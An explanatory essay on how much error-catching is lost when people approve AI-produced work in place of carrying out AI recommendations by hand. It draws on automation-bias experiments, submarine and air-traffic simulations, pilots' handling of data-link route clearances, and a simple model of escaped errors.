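# The implicit review lost when humans no longer carry out what AI recommends

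## Advice, execution and finished work

An AI system can tell a person how to do a task, or it can do the task and ask the person to approve it. Computer support, a running example in Crowston and Bolici (2020), *Impacts of the Use of Machine Learning on Work Design*, shows the difference. Suppose a shared drive has vanished from someone's laptop. An AI system could read the problem report and tell a technician to delete a stored password and reconnect the drive under a new server name. The technician would then open the settings, find and delete the password, type the name and check whether the drive comes back. Alternatively, the system could prepare all of those changes and show the technician a summary with an "approve" button.

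A technician who carries out an AI's recommendation may notice a problem while doing the work, such as that the server belongs to another department or that two other programs need the password. Nobody assigned this check. It happens only because a person is doing the work, so it is lost when people no longer do it. The evidence on how useful the check was is mixed.

A *recommendation* is AI output that has no effect until a person acts on it. *Execution* is the work of turning a recommendation into an action or a finished product. An *artefact* is a finished product that an AI delivers ready for use, such as a message, an order, a code change or a proof. *Implicit review* is the inspection that happens as a side effect of executing a recommendation by hand. *Deliberate review* is a separate step to find errors before an artefact or action takes effect. *Approval* means only letting something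 go ahead, whether or not the person has inspected it.

People feel a difference between being advised and having something done for them. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), participants choosing an AI advisor could decline to use one. They declined at rates of 11% to 13% when the AI would only be consulted and 37% to 40% when it would act. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) followed 20 students using a general-purpose agent. Their wish to approve its steps averaged 2.50 to 2.85 on advisory and low-stakes tasks and 4.65 for an email.

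People who want to be asked before an assistant acts may still not read what they are asked to approve. In an experiment reported in *When History Overrides Intent* (Yang, 2026), participants decided to pull out of a fictional investment and told an assistant to write the cancellation letter. For 60 of them, the scripted assistant wrote a letter that only suspended the investment. The screen showed the full text but did not flag the change. Forty-five people sent the letter, seven objected to the substance and sent a corrected one, and eight sent nothing. Of the 60 other people who received the correct letter, seven also sent nothing. Some of the 45 may have read the letter and accepted the change, since 34 of them later said they intended to suspend the investment. The other 11 still wanted to cancel. No group wrote the letter themselves, so the experiment cannot show that doing so would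 have worked better, although someone who meant to cancel seems unlikely to write a suspension by accident.

Sending such a letter unread would be an example of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely on an automated system's output instead of checking for oneself. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes its two usual forms, the *commission error* of acting on wrong automated advice and the *omission error* of missing a problem because the system did not flag it.

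Carrying out an aid's advice by hand does not reliably protect against its omissions or its wrong directives. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes an experiment with 80 undergraduates on a simulated flying task. Half of them had an aid that announced events and told them which button to press. Out of 100 events, the aid stayed silent on six and gave a wrong directive on six others. The participants knew that the aid was fallible and that their gauges and map were always correct. On average, those with the aid missed 2.44 of the six unannounced events, against 0.18 for those without it. They also followed 3.92 of the six wrong directives, though they pressed every button themselves and the correct reading was on the same screen. Their *catch rate*, the share of existing errors that a check detects, was therefore about 35% for wrong directives. The aided group still did better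 overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68.

Laborious execution doesn't guarantee that people will catch errors either. Kahn and colleagues describe how a faulty accounting system at the UK Post Office, which involved no AI, led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters. Prosecutions take a great deal of human work, yet the people doing it kept believing the system despite substantial evidence that it was wrong.

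### The step from choosing to acting

In 2000 the human-factors researchers Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens divided the work that automation can take over into four stages, which Crowston and Bolici adopt for machine learning:

1. acquiring information
2. analysing it
3. choosing an action
4. carrying it out

For the lost drive, the four stages are reading the report, working out that the server has a new name, deciding to reconnect the drive, and changing the settings. A machine can take over one stage and leave the next to a person. Implicit review, if it exists, happens between the third stage, choosing an action, and the fourth, carrying it out.

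Who carries out a decision is a separate question from who makes it. In the pattern that Crowston and Bolici call decision support, the system suggests and a human makes the final selection, but either a human or a machine may carry it out. The technician can therefore still make the final decision but no longer carry it out. The boundary between advice and execution is less clear when an AI produces drafts, because an AI that writes a letter has done nearly all of the fourth stage and left the human one click.

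Crowston and Bolici also give a reason to expect losses at this boundary. When people carry out decisions, their abilities and behaviour act as a buffer between the automated task and the work around it. Under full automation, designers have to find the "hidden embedded tasks" that people were performing and make them explicit. At the support desk, for example, technicians learn from problem reports when a system is starting to fail, and automating the desk removes that source of knowledge. Their paper is conceptual and does not measure how large such buffers are.

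### Bainbridge's operators

The best-known argument about people in this position comes from *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which is about industrial process control, with some examples from the cockpit. Bainbridge observed that designers automate what they can and leave the operator to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails. Both jobs need skills and knowledge that the operator used to get from running the process by hand.

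When a computer runs a plant, the operator is left to monitor it, and even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Operators who controlled by hand would come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process, but a monitor who has to act suddenly has no such picture of the plant's current state. The computer was chosen because it decides faster than the operator and weighs more factors, so the operator cannot check in real time that it is following its rules, and can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. If the computer was used because human judgement was not good enough, it is unclear whose judgement should win, and Bainbridge concluded that the monitor "has been given an impossible task".

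She wrote that people who control a process by hand notice odd behaviour in the variables they look at as part of the job, but may be as poor as anyone at noticing changes in the rest. A classic way to keep operators alert while monitoring was to make them keep a written log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. She saw little point in having an operator merely relay a computer's instructions to the controls, since a machine could do this more reliably.

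Not all of this applies to AI artefacts. The reader of a letter can go back over a paragraph, so the half-hour limit has little bearing on a single document. It becomes relevant when artefacts or requests for permission arrive in a stream. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a position paper that draws on other people's studies, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply Bainbridge's irony to AI agents, which carry out many steps with little direction. Agents ask for approval repeatedly until users stop paying close attention to what they are approving, which is known as approval fatigue. The timing also differs, because skills fade over months or years of disuse, while implicit review is lost with the first artefact that nobody had to make.

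### What execution may force on a person

The claim that doing something yourself makes you check it combines several mechanisms, and some could be real even if others are not. We can treat four of them as separate hypotheses and test them against cases from cockpits, hospitals and software.

The simplest source of implicit review is contact, since carrying out a recommendation may require a person to handle each part of it. A technician who types a server name has at least seen it, while someone who clicks "approve" under a summary may not have. Bainbridge's remark about the variables that operators handle fits this, but her remark about the log counts against it. In Skitka's experiment, participants had to see the directive to press the button, but they didn't have to look at the gauge that contradicted it.

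A person carrying out advice also has to fit it to the circumstances. A technician told to "delete the stored password" on a laptop that holds three must look at the machine to decide which one is meant, and may then notice that the advice doesn't suit the situation. If most implicit review happens this way, it should shrink as recommendations become more exact, because an instruction that names the password, the menu and the new value leaves the technician nothing to work out. Most of the check could then be gone before the AI executes anything.

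People who carry out a recommendation themselves also get feedback from the results, such as a server rejecting a name or a drive coming back empty. Bainbridge cites evidence that people using manual control often learn enough about the results of their actions within a few seconds to correct their own errors. People make the same kinds of error when they set up automatic equipment that gives them too little feedback. This feedback cannot reveal a *silent defect*, an error that triggers no failed test, warning or other visible sign. It also doesn't strictly require a human, since a system that carries out the steps could detect the server's rejection too.

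Last, execution takes time and happens in steps, so a person can stop partway. Someone can have second thoughts after removing the password but before reconnecting the drive, even without learning anything new. Approval also offers a chance to stop, but often only once, when everything is ready and going ahead is easiest.

It matters which of these provided the review, because each would need a different replacement. A careful reader can restore contact, but restoring feedback requires someone to run the finished work and see what happens.

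### A model of escaped errors

An *escaped error* is one that passes every check and takes effect. Let *e* be the AI's error rate, *x* the catch rate of execution, *s* the rate at which the person adds slips of their own, and *r* the catch rate of any later review. When a person executes the recommendation, the escaped-error rate is

(e(1 − x) + s) × (1 − r)

When the AI delivers the artefact directly, it is

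e × (1 − r′)

where *r′* is the catch rate of whatever review the artefact then gets. If the AI makes extra mistakes of its own in carrying the work out, they belong in *e*.

As an invented example, suppose *e* is 5%, *x* is 40%, *s* is 1%, and both kinds of later review catch 50% of errors. Out of 100 recommendations, five are wrong. Human execution catches two and adds one slip, which leaves four errors. Review removes half of those, so the escaped-error rate is 2.0%. With direct production, review removes half of the original five, and the rate is 2.5%. Deliberate review would have to catch 60% of errors to make up for the loss of human execution.

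In general the break-even value of *r′* is r + (x − s/e)(1 − r). Execution by hand helps only while *ex* is greater than *s*, that is, while people catch more of the AI's errors than they add slips. A more accurate AI makes that condition harder to meet:

| AI error rate (e) | Escaped, by hand | Escaped, direct | Catch rate needed to break even (r′) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.0% | 2.5% | 60% |
| 2.5% | 1.25% | 1.25% | 50% |
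| 1% | 0.8% | 0.5% | 20% |

On these figures, once the AI errs only 1% of the time, hand execution does more harm than good.

The table assumes fixed catch rates, but people's catch rates may change. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of how people oversee AI agents, found that repeated success lowered the value participants saw in continued checking. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) shows that a sensible worker would behave this way. In his model, the chance of finding a defect rises with checking time, but more and more slowly, and the worker weighs each minute against the cost of letting a defect escape. Suppose a defect takes five minutes to find on average and ten to repair, and costs 600 if it escapes. Checking is then worthwhile only while the AI's error rate is above about 0.85%. At an error rate of 5%, the best plan is nearly nine minutes of checking, which catches 83% of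 defects. At 2%, it is a little over four minutes, which catches 58%. In both cases, about 0.85% of drafts go out with a defect. Until the AI's error rate falls below that threshold, improvements in the AI reduce checking time but not the share of drafts that go out with a defect.

A worker who overrates the AI does even worse, though Lijo tested this on AI reviewers, not people. A reviewer told that the drafting model erred a tenth as often as it really did checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs instead of none.

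Volume affects the number of escaped errors more than accuracy does. Suppose a team used to execute 100 recommendations a week, with two escaped errors, and now approves 300 artefacts a week. At the same 5% error rate and a 50% catch rate, 7.5 errors escape, even if review time triples too. According to *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), the number of outputs multiplied by the time each review needs must not exceed the reviewers' available time. Beyond that point, some outputs go unreviewed or all of them get less attention, and undetected errors rise with volume. If the team's total review time stays the same, each artefact gets a third as much, the catch rate on Lijo's curve falls from 50% to about 21%, and roughly 12 errors escape each week. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, reach a similar result from queueing theory. When work piles up, each minute of checking delays everything behind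 it, so a rational reviewer lets more drafts through unread.

However, direct production frees the time that execution used to take. On the same curve, with defects taking an average of five minutes to find, raising the catch rate from 50% to 60% takes little more than one extra minute per item. If execution took longer than that, a team that keeps its output constant can replace the lost check and still save time. But if output triples, holding escaped errors at two a week requires a catch rate of 87%, which takes about 50 hours of review a week, up from six.

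These results all assume independence, because multiplying (1 − x) by (1 − r) treats later review as equally good at finding the errors that execution missed and the errors that execution would have caught. That is doubtful when the same person does both. A technician who does not know that the server belongs to another department will still not know it when rereading the ticket ten minutes later. If review would have caught every error that execution catches, then with the original numbers the escaped-error rate when people carry out the advice by hand rises from 2.0% to 3.0%, which is worse than direct production. If execution and review catch entirely different errors, the rate falls to 1.0%.

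So which arrangement is safer can depend on how far the checks catch the same errors, which separate catch rates don't show. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) argues that human and AI failures are most dangerous when they are correlated, as when a person defers uncritically to a wrong output, and calls for evaluations that measure joint detection. For execution and review, that means planting known errors and recording which checks catch each one.

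## Submarine tracking: following a recommendation or watching it carried out

In *Should We Just Let the Machines Do It?*, Tatasciore, Bowden and colleagues (2022) gave two groups the same automation in a simulated submarine task, had only one group carry out its output by hand, and then made the automation fail. This is one way to measure what carrying out the output by hand contributes. Participants watched the position and heading of contacts, the other vessels around the submarine. They had to classify each contact, mark the point where it would pass closest, and dive when necessary.

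One group of participants had no automation. A second had automation that recommended actions for them to carry out, and a third had automation that carried out the actions for them. Late in the task, the automation made wrong classifications, which it recommended to the second group and entered itself for the third.

Until that point, automation that acted worked better than automation that recommended. Both lowered workload compared with working unaided. Recommendations improved performance on the work they covered, but participants who received them did worse on the rest of the job. Automatic implementation made the covered work perfect by default without worsening performance on the rest. It also did not reduce participants' ability to do the job by hand afterwards or their *situation awareness*, which is their grasp of what is going on around them and what is likely to happen next.

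When the automation failed, people whose automation acted for them were less likely to detect the failure than people who received recommendations. Right after the failure, the first group also classified contacts less accurately than people who had worked without automation throughout. This second comparison leaves out the people who received recommendations, so it does not show that recommendations would have prevented the drop in accuracy.

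This directly supports implicit review, but the execution was very simple. Someone who receives a classification only has to enter it, without adapting it to the circumstances. If execution produced the extra detections, it probably did so through contact, because participants had to deal with each vessel in turn and might notice that its track didn't fit the advice.

Attention could explain the result equally well. People who must enter classifications have to keep returning to that task, as they would if the software merely forced them to look. People whose automation enters the classifications for them can spend that time on other tasks, which may be why the rest of their work did not suffer. This shift in attention would then explain both the benefit and the harm, and entering classifications by hand would matter only because it keeps people checking the contacts. To separate the two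 explanations, an experiment would need another group that had to inspect each contact but did not enter anything.

The awareness result counts against the simplest version of the attention account. If these participants had just stopped watching, they should have known less about the situation than people working by hand, but they did not. They may have known where the vessels were without comparing that knowledge with the classifications.

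The timing of the failure may matter too. Molloy and Parasuraman (1996), in *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure*, used a flight simulation that combined tracking, fuel management and engine monitoring. People were worse at noticing a single failure of automatic control than at noticing engine malfunctions under manual control. More of them detected the failure in the first ten minutes of a half-hour session than in the last ten. People are therefore probably least watchful late in a task, and the gap between the submarine groups might have been different if the failure had come near the start.

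### When the machine waits for confirmation

*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) made a similar comparison and found no such difference. In its first experiment, 56 engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. The system ran itself until a part failed. The students then had to identify the fault, order the right repair from a menu, and control the affected subsystem by hand for the 60 seconds the repair took.

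A quarter of the students worked unaided, and the rest had one of three aids. One only diagnosed the fault, one also listed the necessary actions, and one also carried out those actions as soon as the student confirmed the diagnosis and plan. The students had trained for a full session and passed a test. The researchers told them that the aid was reliable but not perfect, and that they should check each diagnosis before ordering a repair. After 18 correct diagnoses, the aid gave a wrong one.

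| Aid | Who carries out the repair plan | Students who got the critical fault wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | Student | 1 of 14 |
| Diagnosis | Student | 6 of 14 |
| Diagnosis and list of actions | Student | 7 of 14 |
| Diagnosis, list and execution | Machine, after confirmation | 5 of 14 |

Having an aid at all did far more damage than having the aid carry out the actions. Students who carried out the listed actions themselves caught the wrong diagnosis 50% of the time, compared with 64% for those whose aid acted for them. With groups of 14, the margin of error on that difference is about ±36 percentage points, so the experiment could easily have missed a substantial effect in either direction.

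The two experiments also differ in whether people had to make a decision. In the capsule, students had to decide on every diagnosis, because nothing happened until they confirmed, whereas in the submarine task the automation's classifications took effect by default. Perhaps people catch more errors when they have to decide, whether or not they then do the work. That would reconcile the results, and it would mean an approval step could preserve much of the check, but neither experiment tested it.

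Manzey and colleagues counted an error as soon as a student ordered the wrong repair, near the start of execution. The student got feedback only afterwards, when the warning light stayed red and they had to keep controlling the subsystem, so anything they learned from it came too late to affect the count. The finding is therefore evidence against contact as a safeguard, but it provides little evidence about feedback.

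Automatic execution did change how the students checked. While the diagnoses were correct, students whose aid acted for them settled on the right repair in 20.9 seconds on average, against 28.3 and 28.5 seconds with the other two aids. Some of that gap may be the time it takes to find a repair in a menu. But they also checked less thoroughly when a fault was hard to verify. For most faults, reading two to four values was enough. The hardest ones also required changing something in the system and watching how it responded. Students whose aid acted for them usually read the values but tended to skip this test. They were the only aided group that never had to work the controls during a repair, and Manzey and colleagues suggest that the habit of leaving the controls alone carried over into their checking. Carrying out repairs by hand may therefore keep people in the practice of testing a system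 as well as reading its values.

Reading the values was often not enough to catch the error. Of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every value they needed to see that it was wrong. Students who caught the error slowed down when the values contradicted the aid, while those who missed it kept their usual pace.

In a second experiment, 88 students all used the aid that acted after confirmation. The researchers stopped the simulation right after each student had accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis and asked what the student had seen. Eleven students had accepted the diagnosis. Six of them had not opened all the necessary values. The other five had, but four of those could not report the values correctly, including three who remembered a normal nitrogen flow when the actual flow was much lower. The fifth knew that the evidence contradicted the aid but followed it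 anyway, and could not clearly say why.

Like Bainbridge's log-keepers, these students could handle information without taking it in, even when it disproved the diagnosis. Merely handling information is therefore weak protection against errors.

Seeing the aid fail made a bigger difference than the type of aid had made in the first experiment. Half of the 88 students saw the aid give a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session, and only two of those 44 accepted a later wrong one. Nine of the 44 who had not seen it fail accepted the later one. The number of correct diagnoses just before it, five or 20, made no significant difference. Students who had seen the early failure slowly regained trust as the aid kept giving correct diagnoses, but they still checked 97.4% of the necessary values, compared with 92.0% for the other students.

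A single failure in the submarine task shows only how people respond when the automation first goes wrong, which matters where failures are rare. People who use an AI system every day have usually seen it make mistakes, so the difference between carrying out a recommendation and watching it carried out could be smaller or larger for them.

An earlier experiment by Lorenz and colleagues, which Manzey and colleagues discuss, used almost the same capsule task but gave people a veto. The most automated aid acted after a fixed interval unless the participant stopped it. Its users spent more time cross-checking diagnoses than people who had to carry out the recommended actions themselves. They could not finish sooner by confirming early, so they had less reason to rush. Manzey and colleagues caution that differences in time pressure and strong practice effects make the result hard to interpret.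 Still, it suggests that the design of the approval step can affect checking as much as who carries out the actions.

### Larger groups and more failures

Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, ran a much larger comparison, with 204 students in a simulated air traffic control task. For half of them, the automation highlighted pairs of aircraft at the same altitude on converging paths. The student then judged whether the two would come too close and, if so, changed the altitude of one. For the other half, the automation changed the altitude itself. In both conditions it missed the same six of 30 conflicts, which the students had to find and resolve without help.

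The two groups did not differ significantly in the share of missed conflicts they resolved, but the students whose automation normally acted for them took 12.1 seconds longer. Whether such a delay matters depends on how soon an error takes effect. A controller who notices a conflict 12 seconds late may still have time to separate the aircraft, but someone who notices a mistake 12 seconds after sending an email can no longer prevent it.

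This comparison differs slightly from the one in the submarine experiment. When the air traffic automation highlighted two aircraft, the student still had to decide whether they were in conflict, so the highlighting was not a recommendation. The faster group therefore did more of the judging as well as more of the acting, and either could explain its speed. The automation also failed differently in the two experiments. The air traffic automation missed something, which can lead to an omission error, whereas the submarine automation produced a wrong classification that people could accept.

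Automatic execution might sometimes help people catch the automation's errors by reducing their workload, provided they are still looking for errors. In the same experiment, students rated their workload on a ten-point scale every three minutes. For each point a student's workload rose above that student's own average, the odds of resolving a missed conflict fell by a factor of 1.75. Fatigue had a similar but smaller effect. However, the group with automatic resolution reported only slightly lower workload, and the difference was not statistically significant.

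The broadest evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues. It looked at the *degree of automation*, which rises when a machine does more within any of the four stages of work or takes on later stages. According to a summary by Griffiths and colleagues, a higher degree of automation went with lower workload and better routine performance, but also with poorer situation awareness and poorer performance after the automation failed. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because the higher the tree, the harder it falls. The submarine experiment only partly fits this pattern, because its participants were worse at detecting the failure but no less aware of the situation.

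The meta-analysis cannot show how much it helps to have a person carry out the action, because its scale for the degree of automation combines several changes. Adding a recommended response to a plain alarm raises the degree of automation, even though a person carries out the response in both cases. Performance after failures could worsen as automation increases mainly because machines take over the analysis and the choice of action.

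It is also unclear how far the pattern extends beyond the laboratory. Most of the experiments behind it, like the submarine experiment, used novices. In 2020 Jamieson and Skraaning reported little support for the lumberjack effect among professional operators in realistic simulations. Wickens and colleagues replied that the study had too little statistical power to rule the effect out, and that the operators had reported poorer cooperation with the more automated systems and more trouble staying involved in the work. Experienced submariners might recognise a wrong classification that a novice would accept, but years of seeing the automation be right might also make them less likely to check it.

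Some of the same researchers have studied whether a second aid can make up for what people miss when automation acts. *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure* (2025), which also used simulated air traffic control, concludes that adding a less automated aid could help, as long as it keeps working when the automation that acts fails. If both fail together, the extra aid could make things worse. For AI artefacts, this means that a warning system that shares the AI's blind spots could leave a reviewer worse off than having no warning system.

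## Cockpit clearances: typing a new route or loading it

In the submarine experiment, entering classifications by hand took little work and seemed to help people notice the failure. Typing a new route into an aircraft's computer takes an airline pilot much more work, because the route may contain several named points, altitudes and speeds. If handling every part of an instruction leads people to check it, pilots should catch many errors while typing.

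Air traffic control gives each flight a *clearance*, which is permission to follow a particular route at particular altitudes. Controllers often amend it during the flight because of weather, traffic or a change of runway. When the amendment comes by radio, a pilot writes it down and repeats it to the controller (a *read-back*). One of the pilots then types the changes into the flight management computer, which calculates the path and guides the autopilot along it. The computer displays the modified route, and the autopilot follows it only after the pilot presses a key to execute it.

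With a *data link*, the amendment reaches the aircraft as a digital message. If the equipment allows, the pilot can load the new route into the flight management computer with a keystroke or two. The pilot no longer has to type the route but can still decide whether to accept the clearance. Clearances come from a human controller rather than an AI system, but the pilot has a similar choice between turning an instruction into a route by hand and accepting a route that is ready to fly.

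There were good reasons to get rid of the typing. In *An Evaluation of Automation for Flight Path Management in Transport Category Aircraft*, Chandra (1989) pointed out that when one pilot is typing and the other is flying, neither is free to look out for other aircraft. Some airlines prohibited reprogramming at low altitudes.

### Six pilots and three ways of receiving a clearance

In Chandra's experiment, six pilots qualified on the Boeing 757 and 767 flew simulated trips into Denver. Some of the amended clearances were unacceptable. One might send the aircraft through a thunderstorm, for example, or to Colorado Springs instead of Denver. The pilots knew that amendments would come more often than usual, but not that some would be wrong. They dealt with 60 unacceptable clearances, which reached them in three ways:

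| How the clearance arrived | Read-back | Entering the route | Errors never noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voice | Yes | Typed | 1 of 19 |
| Text | No | Typed | 3 of 20 |
| Text, with the route on a map | No | Loaded | 4 of 21 |

The pilots missed more errors when they had less to do, but the numbers are too small to mean much, and Chandra judged their awareness to be comparable across the three conditions. The design also changed several things at once. Switching from voice to text removed the read-back and added a written message, but pilots still typed the route, and misses rose from 5% to 15%. Switching from text to the map removed the typing and added a picture of the route, and misses rose only to 19%. If typing had helped pilots catch errors, the picture may have made up for most of the loss.

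The timing of pilots' detections is more informative. Before accepting the clearance, they caught seven of the 21 errors shown on the map, five of the 20 shown as text and four of the 19 given by voice. They usually handled the rest like normal clearances. The errors they caught later took slightly longer to catch, on average, than an acceptable route took to enter, so many pilots may have noticed the problem while looking over the route after typing it in.

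When time was short, pilots who were typing a route change entered and executed only the first part, let the autopilot start on it, and then considered the rest. Typing the change let them stop partway, although Chandra did not measure whether this helped them find errors. Loading a route enters all of it at once. Some pilots always checked their charts before accepting a loaded route, some checked afterwards, and some never did.

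Pilots on a shared radio frequency also hear the controller talking to other aircraft, which helps them picture the traffic and anticipate their own next amendment. A data link message goes to only one aircraft, so moving from voice to data link can make errors harder to notice even if pilots still type in the new route.

### Nine pilots and four procedures

In *An Experimental Study of the Effects of Automation on Pilot Situational Awareness*, Hahn and Hansman (1992) tried to separate these factors in a simulator at MIT. Nine airline pilots, averaging more than 13,000 flying hours, flew ten descents into airports in the northeastern United States. A researcher acted as the second pilot. On each descent, the pilot received five amended clearances, two of which were wrong. One led into a storm visible on the weather radar, and the other contained a routing error.

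The clearance came by voice, as text, or as a flashing route on the map. Separately, the researchers varied what the pilot had to do with it. They started from the idea that pilots' awareness depends on how many times they go over the information, so they ranked four procedures by the number of reviews:

| Pilot reads the clearance back | Pilot types the route | Number of reviews |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 1 |
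| Yes | No | 2 |
| No | Yes | 2 |
| Yes | Yes (normal practice at the time) | 3 |

The pilots dealt with 163 erroneous clearances, 83 that led into weather and 80 with routing errors. Of the routing errors, 28 sent the aircraft in an illogical direction. The researchers set these aside because controllers often order such detours to space out traffic, so accepting one was not clearly a mistake. That left 52 unambiguous routing errors.

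Pilots caught 64% of these errors when the route loaded automatically and 42% when they typed it. If only the number of reviews mattered, they should have caught more when typing. Read-back seemed to help with automatic loading and hinder with typing, but there were too few cases to be sure of either.

Hahn and Hansman concluded that the type of review matters more than the number of reviews. Typing a new route took pilots much longer than loading it, and may have taken their attention away from where the route would take them. Some pilots commented that automatic loading gave them more time to evaluate a clearance.

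### Typing a wrong route correctly

One of the routing errors shows how a pilot can type every part of a clearance without noticing that it is wrong. An aircraft approaching Baltimore-Washington airport was heading for RUETT, where the instrument approach to runway 33 Left begins. The controller then cleared it to fly direct to BALTO and make the approach to runway 33 Left. But BALTO belongs to the approach to runway 28, so an aircraft that went there would not be in position to land on 33 Left.

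The pilot writes down "BALTO" and "33 Left" and reads them back. The controller hears their own words repeated and confirms them. The pilot then types BALTO, and the computer accepts it because the point exists. Runway 33 Left exists too, and the pilot was already expecting to land there. Every entry is correct, and the only error is the combination of point and runway. To notice it, the pilot must remember where BALTO is, look it up on a chart, or see on the map that the line leads to the wrong place. The pilot can type the entries without doing any of these. Similarly, someone who retypes AI-written code could copy every line correctly without noticing that two of them conflict.

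The computer might leave a gap in the route between BALTO and the approach. The pilot might not notice it, because in Chandra's simulator a gap appeared whenever a pilot inserted a new point.

Typing could help more with another of the errors, in which a pilot bound for Washington National was told to expect runway 13, which National does not have. If the computer lists only the runways at the destination, a pilot who tries to select runway 13 will immediately find that it isn't there. This feedback comes from execution, so the pilot would get it even without thinking about whether the clearance made sense.

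Read-back is a narrower check than either of these, because it mainly tests whether the pilot heard the controller correctly. It is also less reliable for long clearances. *Flightcrew Human Factors in Message Complexity and Clearance Negotiation* (Cardosi and Lennertz, 2022), a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), cites an earlier analysis of radio calls around airports in which clearances with four or more pieces of information accounted for 26% of the read-backs but 51% of the read-back errors.

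The clearances into storms were much easier to catch. Pilots in the MIT experiment noticed 96% of them, with no significant difference between typing and loading. When the clearance appeared as a route on the map, pilots rejected every one straight away. The map also displayed the weather radar, so they could see the route cross the storm. When the clearance came by voice or as text, they rejected only a little over half before reading back, typing or accepting it. They caught most of the remaining errors later, perhaps because typing or loading the route had by then put it on the map as well.

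Pilots also caught routing errors significantly more often when they saw the route on the map than when they heard the clearance by voice. In both cases, the map showed the new route next to something pilots could check it against, such as a storm or the old route. Reading back and typing only made pilots go over the clearance again.

### Weighing the MIT result

The evidence for a difference between typing and loading is weak. The percentages imply roughly 30 routing errors with loading and 20 with typing, so the 22-point difference has a margin of error of about ±27 points. Even that margin may be too small, because it treats every clearance as independent although each pilot dealt with several. Hahn and Hansman said they had too little data to confirm the trend.

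Several features of the experiment also favoured loading. The simulator had a personal computer keyboard whose layout differed from the one in the cockpit, so typing may have demanded more attention than usual. Half of the typing runs used voice and only a quarter used the map, whereas loading runs used voice, text and the map equally. An error counted as missed if the pilot had not rejected the clearance before a replacement arrived. Because typing took longer, it left less time to notice a problem.

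For these reasons, the experiment does not establish that typing makes pilots miss errors. It does suggest that typing is a poor safeguard, because pilots missed more than half of the routing errors when typing. They may do worse in ordinary flying, because two of every five amendments in the simulator were wrong, which could have made them suspicious. Pilots whom Chandra surveyed reported that unacceptable clearances are rare.

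Other research suggests the opposite. *An Investigation of Flight Deck Data Link in the Terminal Area* (Martin, Dulchinos and colleagues, 2013) cites a thesis by Logsdon (1996), *An examination of data link autoload and message length*, as evidence that crews may be less likely to detect errors in a clearance when they load it than when they enter it by hand. Both results could be right if they involve different kinds of error. Typing might help crews notice an entry that is odd on its own, such as an implausible altitude, but not a conflict between two entries that each look normal.

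### When the computer does more than the pilot expects

In the MIT experiment, the mistake was always in the clearance. A route can also go wrong when the clearance is sound but the computer carries it out in a way the pilot doesn't expect. Olson (1999), in *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems*, studied both problems among pilots who had to consent before the automation acted. In one experiment, 30 pilots flew eight descents, each with a different conflict. Some conflicts came from incompatible goals within a clearance, and others from the way the automation carried it out.

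The pilots often missed the conflict and so let the action go ahead, especially when short of time. They did worst with conflicts in how the automation carried out the clearance, and were most likely to miss one when the automation did more than they expected. Olson's explanation is that pilots could not predict what the system would do, so they did not know what to look for, and the system gave them little feedback about its goals and actions.

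High trust in air traffic control also contributed to missed conflicts. So did low trust in the automation, which doesn't fit the usual account of automation bias. Scepticism about a system apparently doesn't help much if people can't tell what it is about to do.

These findings concern pilots who gave consent, and do not show how well they would have done if they had typed the changes themselves. But someone who types a change knows what they have entered and roughly what should appear on the screen. Typing could help people notice extra or missing changes, even if it does little to help them spot a bad instruction.

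### Routes that load incompletely

Loading a route has since become part of everyday flying. The Data Communications Implementation Team's *NAS Data Communications Guide* (2017) explains that US airport towers with the right equipment send departure clearances and their revisions by data link. One type of message changes only part of a route, by clearing the aircraft to a named point via certain other points. Cardosi and Lennertz describe two mistakes crews make with it. The more common is flying straight to the named point. The other is loading the message without adding the standard departure, the published path out of the airport, which must be entered separately.

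In 2022 the FAA recorded 20 deviations at Teterboro Airport in New Jersey by aircraft whose crews had received such messages, according to OPSGROUP, a membership organisation for people in flight operations. The crews had not reloaded the departure, and controllers had to act quickly to keep the aircraft away from other traffic.

OPSGROUP also describes a Boeing 777 crew at New York's JFK airport who received a route change while taxiing, under considerable pressure to get moving. They read the top of the message as an instruction to fly direct to a point called YNKEE. Loading the new route removed the departure from their flight plan, and they overlooked the departure assigned further down the message. As soon as they took off, controllers asked why they were not following it.

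One pilot who commented on OPSGROUP's article wrote that loading a route on their aircraft also erased the cruise altitude, which in turn erased the performance figures, take-off speeds and departure runway. The pilot complained that one button press undid nearly an hour of setup and checks before departure, and would rather type in the one point that had changed. In a case like this, loading creates more work than typing because the crew has to check the whole plan again.

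Even experienced users can find it hard to know what a message will change. Cardosi and Lennertz cite a 2001 survey of Boeing 747-400 pilots, 90 of whom had received loadable messages. Of those, 36% found it moderately difficult or difficult to predict which part of a message would load, and 24% had similar trouble knowing where to review the changes.

This uncertainty may explain a surprising result from Martin and colleagues, who had ten airline crews fly a Boeing 747-400 simulator into San Francisco. The crews took longer to acknowledge data link clearances they could load than ones they could not. Martin and colleagues suggest that the crews may have examined the loadable clearances more closely, or needed time to work out which parts would load. The researchers counted misstatements and requests for clarification, but not how many wrong clearances the crews caught, so it is unclear whether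 the extra time helped them catch more.

Data link does not require a spoken read-back to the controller, but the crews in this simulation had their own procedures for checking a message before accepting it. At some airlines, one pilot read it aloud and waited for the other to confirm. At others, both pilots silently read a printed copy and then discussed it. These deliberate reviews give a second person the chance to notice that a clearance makes no sense. Hahn and Hansman had suggested something similar. Read-back, which pilots could do within the cockpit, looked most promising when combined with automatic loading.

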